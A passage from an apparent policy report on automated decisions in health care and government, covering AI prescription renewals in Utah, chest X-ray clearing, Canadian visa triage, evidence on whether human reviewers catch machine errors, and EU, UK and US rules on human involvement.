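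*Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect Chest X-rays with No Significant Findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki et al., 2022) tested this kind of clearing on 9,579 X-rays from Finnish primary care. The software cleared only 1,701 of them (18% coverage), and nine of those were cleared wrongly (0.5% selective error). Four of the nine showed a slightly enlarged heart, four showed slight cloudiness in the lungs, and one showed a small amount of fluid. The software missed no critical findings.

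That count could miss errors, because two radiologists looked again at an X-ray only when the software had classed it as normal and the original radiologist hadn't. If the software and the original radiologist had both missed a tumour, the X-ray would have counted as correctly cleared.

The Danish study mentioned earlier, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023) by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, had a stronger reference standard because specialists regraded every image. The software missed one of 617 X-rays with critical findings. It picked up 99% of all abnormal X-rays, while the hospitals' own reports had picked up only 72%. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the radiologists, who knew the patients' histories and may have left out findings that didn't matter.

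In a second Danish study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Plesner and colleagues showed how much the threshold matters. At a sensitivity of 99.9%, the software could clear about a quarter of normal X-rays. At 98%, it could clear about half, but it would miss 20 times as many abnormal ones.

All three studies used past X-rays. Oxipit has claimed that ChestLink made no clinically relevant errors in its pilots, but nobody seems to have published an independent study of its performance after radiologists stopped checking.

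### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah plans to remove review in stages. A state office can temporarily waive legal requirements for companies that want to test AI products. In January 2026 it made an agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot handles requests to renew prescriptions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello, the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract. As with the eye software, the regulatory decision is the state's permission, and the individual renewals are medical decisions.

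The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, checks a pharmacy database for an earlier prescription, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or prescribe controlled substances. The contract listed 192 drugs, and Doctronic left out all injectables. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that the chatbot must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time.

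Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) sets out the contract's three phases. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. They then check 5–10% of decisions each month.

The evidence before launch came from a different task than renewing prescriptions. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Doctronic had compared its system with clinicians in urgent-care video appointments. The system matched the clinicians' diagnosis in four out of five cases and chose a compatible treatment plan in 99%. Someone who renews a blood pressure prescription usually has a diagnosis already. The dangers are a new drug interaction, failing kidneys or an overdue blood test, and the urgent-care study wasn't designed to measure how well the system detects those.

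Results from the first five months of the pilot are more relevant. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. In terms of 1,000 requests, the results look like this:

| | AI recommended renewal | AI referred to a physician |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 720 | 280 |
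| First physician agreed | 655 | 193 |
| First physician disagreed | 65 | 87 |

In the 65 disagreements, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. In the 87 cases, the physician thought the AI had been too cautious. A second physician reviewed the 65 and considered the renewal appropriate in about 43. Counting those, at least one physician approved of 97% of the recommended renewals, which is the pilot's headline figure.

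That figure is biased in the AI's favor. The second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI's recommendation, so the procedure could raise the approval rate but not lower it. A second review of the other 655 might have produced some objections. The physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about dizziness, the physician wouldn't know about it, and the chatbot and the physician would both approve the renewal. To test for this, a physician would have to interview some patients independently.

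The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. That agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the renewals were safe, since two clinicians can overlook the same thing.

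After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreement cases as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office considers the existing safeguards adequate for typical users.

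The first phase requires only 250 patients. Even if none of them received a dangerous renewal, the 95% upper limit on the rate per patient would be 1.2%. If there were none among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the limit would be 0.24%. The monthly checks in the third phase would find rare errors very slowly. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous and Doctronic handled 1,000 a month, a 10% sample would include a dangerous one about once every ten months, and the physician would still have to recognise it.

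In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after it was in place (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the board's argument that a renewal requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making", because a physician may need to adjust the dose or notice a new interaction. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, which answers the objection only for the first phase.

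Changes to the software are another concern. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. The tuned system would then approve some cases that the version that was tested referred to physicians, so the earlier agreement rate wouldn't apply to those cases. Mello similarly warns about vendors making significant changes to a product after it has been accepted.

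It is also unclear who would pay for a patient's injury. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello says courts have not yet decided whether the company has the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that some experts think the system needs FDA oversight as well as state permission, and that company executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

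In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. But in October a physician still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Utah has therefore tested the AI system only with physician review, and its results can't yet show what happens without that review.

Newer pilots in the state follow the same pattern with some improvements. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that can start treatment with any of eight acne creams and gels. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the prescriptions. The first 100 patients' prescriptions are reviewed by a physician before they are issued and the next 400 patients' within about a week afterward, followed by checks of at least 10% a month.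 Each prescription carries a clinician's name even though no clinician writes it, so the later phases will have a form of human sign-off without case-by-case review.

A third company, August AI, plans to renew prescriptions for about 148 drugs, starting with the less risky ones. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI's agreement has clearer terms on liability and requires outside evaluation. HealthDay adds that the company needs written approval before reducing human oversight. Doctronic's agreement would have been stronger with these terms from the start.

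### Visas that software may only approve

Canada's immigration department has automated part of an entitlement decision. In 2018 it began using software on visitor visa applications from China and India, and in 2022 it extended this to all other countries. The software sorts applications using rules that the department derived partly by applying machine learning to past decisions, and experienced officers reviewed those rules. The software can approve a routine applicant's eligibility, which mainly means accepting that they are a genuine visitor who will leave on time. An officer still checks for reasons to keep the person out, such as a criminal record, before issuing the visa.

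The software cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. Every application it doesn't approve goes to an officer, who decides on eligibility in the usual way. This is the one-sided design described earlier, applied to the eligibility half of the decision.

The department said in January 2022 that the software had helped assess more than half a million applications and that eligibility decisions on routine ones were 87% faster. It does not seem to have published an error rate. The software learned from officers' past decisions, which are a weak reference standard because nobody knows how many of the people officers refused would have gone home on time. The department could at least compare how often visitors overstay after automatic approvals and after officers' approvals.

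Even software that never refuses anyone can lead to unequal refusals. Suppose officers wrongly refuse 5% of the eligible applicants they see. If the software approves 80% of eligible applicants from one country and 40% from another, officers will see the remaining 20% of the first group and 60% of the second. They will refuse 1% of all eligible applicants from the first country and 3% from the second, even if they treat both groups identically.

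### What the accepted cases have in common

The four accepted systems all answer a fairly narrow question and have a way to pass uncertain cases to a person. They differ more in how well anyone can check their answers and in who is liable for mistakes.

| | Reference standard | Cases that go to a person | Liability for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | Independent reading centre, with better images | Positive results and ungradable images | Manufacturer accepts it |
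| Normal chest X-rays | Radiologists' readings | Every X-ray not cleared | Not clearly settled |
| Utah renewals | Judgement of the company's physicians | Complex cases, and any on request | Untested in court |
| Canadian visas | Officers' past decisions | Every application not approved | Government answers for the decision |

Only eye screening clearly meets all the conditions. Canada lacks a good reference standard, but a wrong approval there mostly does the applicant no harm, and an officer can still catch a security risk. A weak standard is harder to justify in Utah, because wrongly renewing a prescription can put someone in hospital. Utah could reasonably require independent interviews with a sample of patients before letting Doctronic send prescriptions without prior review.

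The failed systems also met some of these conditions, at least on paper. MiDAS handled a narrow question about wage records, and people in Michigan and Australia could appeal to a person. Both governments eventually paid compensation. But the appeal came after the penalty, and the compensation came years after that. Human review protects people much better when it happens before any harm is done, and liability is a weak incentive when the officials who run a system have moved on by the time compensation is paid.

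The systems' mistakes also had different consequences for the people affected. None of the four accepted systems can impose a penalty or demand money. When a case is uncertain, a patient sees a doctor or an applicant waits for an officer, which takes time. MiDAS and Robodebt, by contrast, treated a lack of response or evidence as proof of a debt.

We should be cautious about comparing these cases, because outsiders have examined the failures far more thoroughly than the apparent successes. Courts, auditors and a royal commission investigated the failures, while most of the favourable evidence comes from developers or the agencies that chose the systems. MiDAS ran for almost two years before Michigan stopped its automatic findings, and only the later review revealed how bad those findings were.

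There is some precedent for letting a machine approve entitlement claims, but letting machines deny them has gone very badly. In enforcement, none of the accepted cases lets a machine find a violation by itself. Product approval has no comparable case. The FDA let the eye software work alone, but officials made that decision after reading the trial results. AIM-NASH only contributes evidence about a drug, and it is still used with a pathologist.

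## Does human review catch the machine's mistakes?

Almost every safeguard described so far relies on a person to notice when the model is wrong. The value of that check depends on two figures: the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects (c), and the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns (w). If the machine errs in a share e of cases, the error rate after review is

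e(1 − c) + w(1 − e)

Here e(1 − c) is the errors the reviewer misses, and w(1 − e) is the new errors they introduce.

### When review adds errors

The table shows what happens when one reviewer checks 10,000 cases from each of two machines. The reviewer corrects 60% of each machine's errors and overturns 1% of its correct answers. Both rates are invented because agencies rarely measure the real ones.

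| | Machine errs in 2% of cases | Machine errs in 0.5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 200 | 50 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 120 | 30 |
| Correct answers the reviewer overturns | 98 | about 100 |
| Errors after review | 178 | about 120 |

The reviewer is equally good in both columns, yet reduces the weaker machine's errors and more than doubles the better machine's. Review reduces errors only if ec is greater than w(1 − e), which means

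e > w ÷ (c + w)

For this reviewer, the break-even rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.6%. If the machine errs less often than that and all errors are equally serious, the agency would do better without the check.

An agency can find out whether review helps without knowing c or w by having experts re-examine only the cases in which the reviewer overruled the machine. If each case has a yes-or-no answer, review reduces errors when more than half of the overrides are right. In the table, 55% of the overrides of the weaker machine are right, compared with 23% for the better one.

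In Utah's prescription pilot, one physician objected to 65 renewals, and a second physician agreed with the AI on about 43 of them. If the second physician was right each time, only a third of the objections were justified, so review added more errors than it removed. But a needless objection may only mean a blood test for the patient, while a bad renewal can put someone in hospital. Ignoring the physicians' time, review was worthwhile if a bad renewal does more than about twice as much harm as a needless delay.

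Checking benefit refusals is also more worthwhile because a wrongful refusal costs more than a wrongful approval. At the costs assumed earlier, $10,000 and $1,000, a reviewer who checks only the machine's proposed refusals saves ten times as much with a correct override as they lose with a mistaken one. This lowers the break-even rate from 1.6% to less than 0.2%, or to about 1% if each review costs $50.

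### Doctors who follow wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them a suggested grade for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

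| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong | Implied error rate on the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column shows the formula applied to the experiment's results. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been wrong on 30% of those mammograms. The most experienced radiologists did only slightly better, and the others did worse.

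These figures don't apply directly to a hospital or an agency. A real product should be wrong far less than 30% of the time, and radiologists can reasonably disagree about a grade, so some of the correct suggestions they rejected may have been matters of opinion. But such disagreement can't easily explain why the least experienced group's success rate fell from about 80% to 20% when the suggestion was wrong.

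*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar pattern in brain scans. Nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave the "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readings, the study could have missed a weaker bias in the experienced readers.

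This is mildly reassuring about AIM-NASH, if the pathologists who check its scores have long experience with liver biopsies. An agency that hires many new staff to check a model's outputs should expect results closer to the top row of the table. LLMs might make the problem worse because their fluent writing can sound more certain than it should. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as plausible but reports finding no study that tested it directly.

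### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does. The paper reports each difference in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

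People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, using only the stronger of the two would have given better results than combining them.

The average combines two opposite effects. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54).

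Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with a study that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at identifying birds in photographs and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified 81% of the birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. They judged only 55% of the hotel reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, which is worse than the AI by itself. They must have overturned at least 5.5% of its correct answers, and more if they also corrected some of its errors.

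Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This is a problem for regulators when a model becomes more accurate than the staff who check it. The agency then has the most to gain from good judgement about the model's remaining errors, but its staff are least likely to provide it.

Much of that research predates today's LLMs. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The two sets of studies hardly overlap, so this is a largely independent test of the earlier finding.

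It is still weak evidence about any particular agency. Results differed greatly between experiments, which included writing and other creative work as well as decisions. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Neither analysis gives a value of c or w for an official who approves benefit decisions drafted by an LLM, so an agency would have to measure those itself.

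### Oversight of a biased system

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre comes closer to an agency's work. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

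One group decided without help. Another received recommendations from a "fair" model that didn't use gender or nationality. The third received them from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this third group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic model as often as others followed the fair one. Those who decided without help tended to favour women. Those who used the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

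Yet the professionals didn't follow either model closely. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret the behavior as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. This combination would be bad for an agency, because the reviewers overruled a lot of useful advice and still let the model's bias affect the outcome.

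The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, although a choice between strangers for a few euros is much less serious than a real loan decision. A more basic reason to expect reviewers to miss bias is that it becomes visible only across many decisions. When a model ranks one man above one woman, the ranking may be reasonable, and nothing in the two files shows whether it would have been different with the genders reversed. An agency should therefore look for bias in its statistics.

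The professionals in this experiment saw only information that the generic model also had. A benefits caseworker can phone the claimant and ask about a missing payslip, which should make errors easier to correct. But some of the professionals' complaints would apply equally to public officials. In interviews, the professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI, and said they couldn't judge its performance or their own because nobody told them how their decisions had turned out.

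### Do reviewers lose their skill?

Staff who stop deciding cases from scratch may get worse at it, which would lower c over time. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths, but still did some examinations without it.

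The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

The study's design makes it hard to know whether AI caused the drop. The researchers compared two periods, and the patients differed between them. They adjusted for the differences they had measured. But Zhou points out that they didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much the doctors find. It is also unclear how patients in the second period came to be examined without AI.

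The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* includes further objections from Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI. Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubts that doctors who averaged almost three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have just changed their habits.

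The Polish researchers told The Hospitalist that detection rates fell more in centres that started with higher rates. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. But a centre's starting rate can be unusually high partly by luck, and it will then tend to fall even without AI.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting effect from using AI. The trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

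| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. However, the trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

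The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it in other examinations. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is removed. That would do little to help an agency whose staff, like the Polish doctors, handle some cases with a model and others without it in the same week.

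In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that losing practice at a task isn't necessarily harmful. Doctors who leave some of the searching to AI may pay more attention to other parts of the examination. Losing practice becomes dangerous if the AI fails or misleads doctors and they no longer have the skill to manage without it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend having doctors work regularly with the AI switched off, and measuring their performance separately with and without it. In their reply, the Polish researchers say that they designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

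A benefits agency could follow this advice fairly cheaply by giving each caseworker a few randomly chosen claims a week without the model's output. If experts then checked those decisions, the agency would also learn how often its staff make mistakes without AI.

### Does a review requirement excuse bad tools?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight give people a job that the evidence suggests they can't do, and legitimise flawed tools. An agency can answer criticism of a model by pointing to the official who has the last word, and so avoid showing that the model is good enough to use. If the model harms someone, the official takes the blame instead of the people who chose or built it.

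Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. The Dutch childcare scandal shows why he is worried. The tax authority could point to a civil servant who had no way to judge the model's scores.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that agencies can design oversight that works. They accept much of the criticism, including that poor oversight can leave people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. But in their framework, an agency explicitly assigns the job to trained people and gives them enough time, information and authority to intervene. Some check individual outputs, while others look for problems across many cases, such as unequal treatment of groups. The agency judges the arrangement by whether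 it makes harm less likely or less severe.

The experiments show that people can sometimes catch the machine's mistakes. The bird watchers corrected most of the AI's mistakes, and the most experienced readers of brain scans ignored its false alarms. Gaube and colleagues offer a framework and a template for documenting oversight, but no trial showing that agencies catch more errors when they use them.

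Green's point about legitimacy also holds when reviewers are good. A careful official could have corrected many of Robodebt's debts, and the scheme would still have been unlawful. Green differs from Gaube and colleagues on what should happen before anyone has measured how well a review process works. Green would make the agency wait for that measurement. That seems right for a model that can stop someone's benefit, but too strict for one that only sets the order in which staff open files.

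Even a well-trained reviewer may have reasons to agree with the machine. Allan Tucker, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out that someone who wrongly overrules an AI has to defend that choice, so agreeing can feel safer. An agency that wants independent judgement should make staff explain a sample of their agreements as well as their overrides.

### Designs for better review

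Review can leave fewer errors when it covers only the cases where the model's confidence is low. In the earlier example of selective prediction, only 30 of the model's 500 errors were among the 6,000 cases with the highest confidence. If the reviewer from the start of this section checked all 10,000 cases, 295 errors would remain. If they checked only the 4,000 uncertain ones, 253 would remain, because checking the other 6,000 would correct 18 errors and introduce about 60.

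The reviewer could also spend two and a half times as long on each case. Osmani objects to the Polish study on the assumption that doctors miss more when they are overworked, which is plausible for officials too. But no agency seems to have published a trial that limited reviewers' caseloads and measured how many more errors they caught.

Another design makes the reviewer decide the case before seeing the machine's answer, so they can't copy it. The agency then needs a way to settle disagreements. Say the machine is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer working alone is wrong in 5%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 10,000 yes-or-no cases, they will disagree on 680 and both be wrong on 10. If the agency always uses the reviewer's answer, it will make 500 errors, compared with 200 if it had used the machine alone. If a senior official settles the 680 disagreements and is right 90% of the time,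 78 errors will remain, including the 10 cases where both were wrong.

In laboratory experiments, people accepted a machine's mistakes less often when they had to commit to their own answer first, although they tended to dislike doing so. The Polish researchers also mention such "cognitive-forcing" techniques as a possible remedy for over-reliance. There is no evidence yet from officials deciding real cases. Because this design requires a full human decision on every case, it saves no labour and makes most sense in product approval, where decisions are few and the stakes are high. A benefits agency could use it on a sample of cases.

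An agency can directly measure the share of errors that reviewers catch by planting errors itself. It adds outputs it knows are wrong to the reviewer's queue, counts how many the reviewer catches, and withdraws the rest before they take effect. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags.

Researchers already plant errors to study automation bias. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) gave six radiologists sham AI results for 90 chest X-rays, 12 of them deliberately wrong. An agency would need many more planted errors to assess one reviewer. Someone who catches 7 of 12 could have a true catch rate from 28% to 85%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50–70%.

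Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. An official who checks 200 cases a week from a machine with a 0.5% error rate will get about one real error a week, and may stop expecting any. One planted error a day would raise the total to about six a week. But the planted errors have to resemble the machine's real ones, or the agency will learn only how well its staff spot obvious fakes.

A second review of a random sample corrects very few errors. If 178 errors remain in 10,000 reviewed cases, a 5% sample will include about nine of them. The second review is mainly useful for measuring the error rate and giving the first reviewers a reason to take care. The random checks at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, mentioned earlier, provide an unusually good test of extra review. Ho and colleagues found that they had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or courts reversed the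 decisions. The Board's checkers were looking for a narrow set of errors, so a broader review might do better. The second reviewer should decide without seeing the machine's answer or the first reviewer's verdict.

Developers often show reviewers an explanation or the model's confidence to help them. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2024 analysis that neither made a significant difference. In their 2026 analysis, they found that people using AI improved more over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation, but this doesn't show that explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes.

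Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising. In the 2026 analysis, the two together compared better with the stronger one working alone when they handled different parts of a task. This comparison was exploratory. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and the result was positive but not statistically significant. In a benefits agency, for example, a model could extract the figures from a claimant's payslips while a caseworker judges whether the claimant's explanation for a gap in earnings is credible.

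Inspections already divide the work between a model and a person. A model selects a hazardous-waste site, and an inspector visits it and bases the finding on evidence the model didn't have. This protects a firm against a false alarm much better than asking an official to approve a risk score.

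## What does the law ask of the person who signs?

The rules on automated decisions in the EU, Britain and the United States cover the reviewer's role but don't require an agency to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Some require a person to make the decision, some require that a person be able to intervene, and some give the affected individual only a right to appeal.

### The European Union

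Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping someone's benefit clearly qualifies. Such decisions are allowed if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Public agencies mostly rely on legal authorisation. With consent or a contract, the person can always obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, Article 22 leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the legislature. The article protects only individuals, so it has little bearing on a drug company's application or a factory inspection.

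An agency's decisions may fall under Article 22 even if an official signs off on every score. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks used to decide whether to lend. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score could count as a decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it.

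Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article generally requires anyone to check each output, but for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

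Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, describes Article 14 as a capability standard. A regulator can check that an agency assigned and trained someone, but Bauer points out that it can't easily verify whether that person would overturn a wrong output. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, says the European Commission's draft guidelines similarly keep a system in the high-risk class if the person added to it cannot overturn its output.

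The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Models that rank factories for inspection or help a regulator assess a drug usually aren't on the list. The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that already need safety certification, such as many medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

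### Britain

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. An organisation may now make most significant decisions automatically if it tells people about the decision, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention if they want it. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so DWP would find it harder to automate decisions about a disability benefit than about one that depends on savings. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

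The safeguards apply only to decisions without such involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026. Tech Times (2026) reports the ICO's view that a reviewer must have the authority, information and genuine capacity to change the outcome before it takes effect. Clicking "approve" without independent analysis doesn't count as involvement. If a hiring manager sees only the candidates an AI system has shortlisted, and lacks the time or authority to override it, the ICO considers that the AI made the decision. The regulator gathered evidence from more than 30 employers and found that many didn't realise they were making automated decisions.

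By this standard, the Dutch civil servants who checked flagged childcare claims without knowing the reason for the score were probably not meaningfully involved.

Part of the draft could conflict with selective prediction. According to Tech Times, the ICO treats it as unfair to give human review to some candidates but not others at the same stage of hiring. If that rule were applied strictly to benefits, it would rule out a system that decides easy claims itself and passes uncertain ones to staff. A system that may only grant claims is easier to defend, because the people who get no review have received what they asked for. The ICO wrote the draft with employers in mind and may take a different view of benefits.

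British benefits law has allowed automation for much longer. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make decisions on the minister's behalf, provided an official is responsible for its operation. A claimant who disagrees can ask DWP to reconsider and then appeal to an independent tribunal.

### US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Its current memorandum, known as M-25-21, is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Most of its safeguards cover only high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as rights, safety or access to government services. OMB presumes that this includes using AI as a principal basis for deciding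 benefit claims, detecting benefit fraud or imposing related penalties. For a high-impact use, an agency must:

1. test the AI before deployment
2. complete an impact assessment
3. monitor its performance and any harmful effects
4. train and assess the staff who operate it
5. ensure suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
6. offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate"
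7. let users and the public give feedback

An independent reviewer within the agency has to examine the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk has to sign it. That official signs for a whole system, which may affect millions of decisions, without having to see any individual case.

The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices if following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Small, temporary pilots are exempt. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the memorandum with its 2024 predecessor, which also required agencies to offer human consideration and a way to opt out of AI decisions that affected people's rights. The current version narrows this to remedies and appeals.

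Later orders don't seem to have changed M-25-21. A December 2025 memorandum added conditions for buying LLMs, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). The September 2026 order on "Super Intelligence" doesn't require agencies to reissue older documents, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026).

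Much depends on what "principal basis" means. Kupor (2026), the director of the Office of Personnel Management, gives the fullest official answer in the memorandum *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. Kupor reasons that an official who independently reviews the underlying record supplies the justification for the decision, so the AI isn't its principal basis. But if officials only nominally review the output and approve it without reading the record, the use is high-impact. It is also high-impact if an official's written reasons for rejecting someone merely repeat the AI's.

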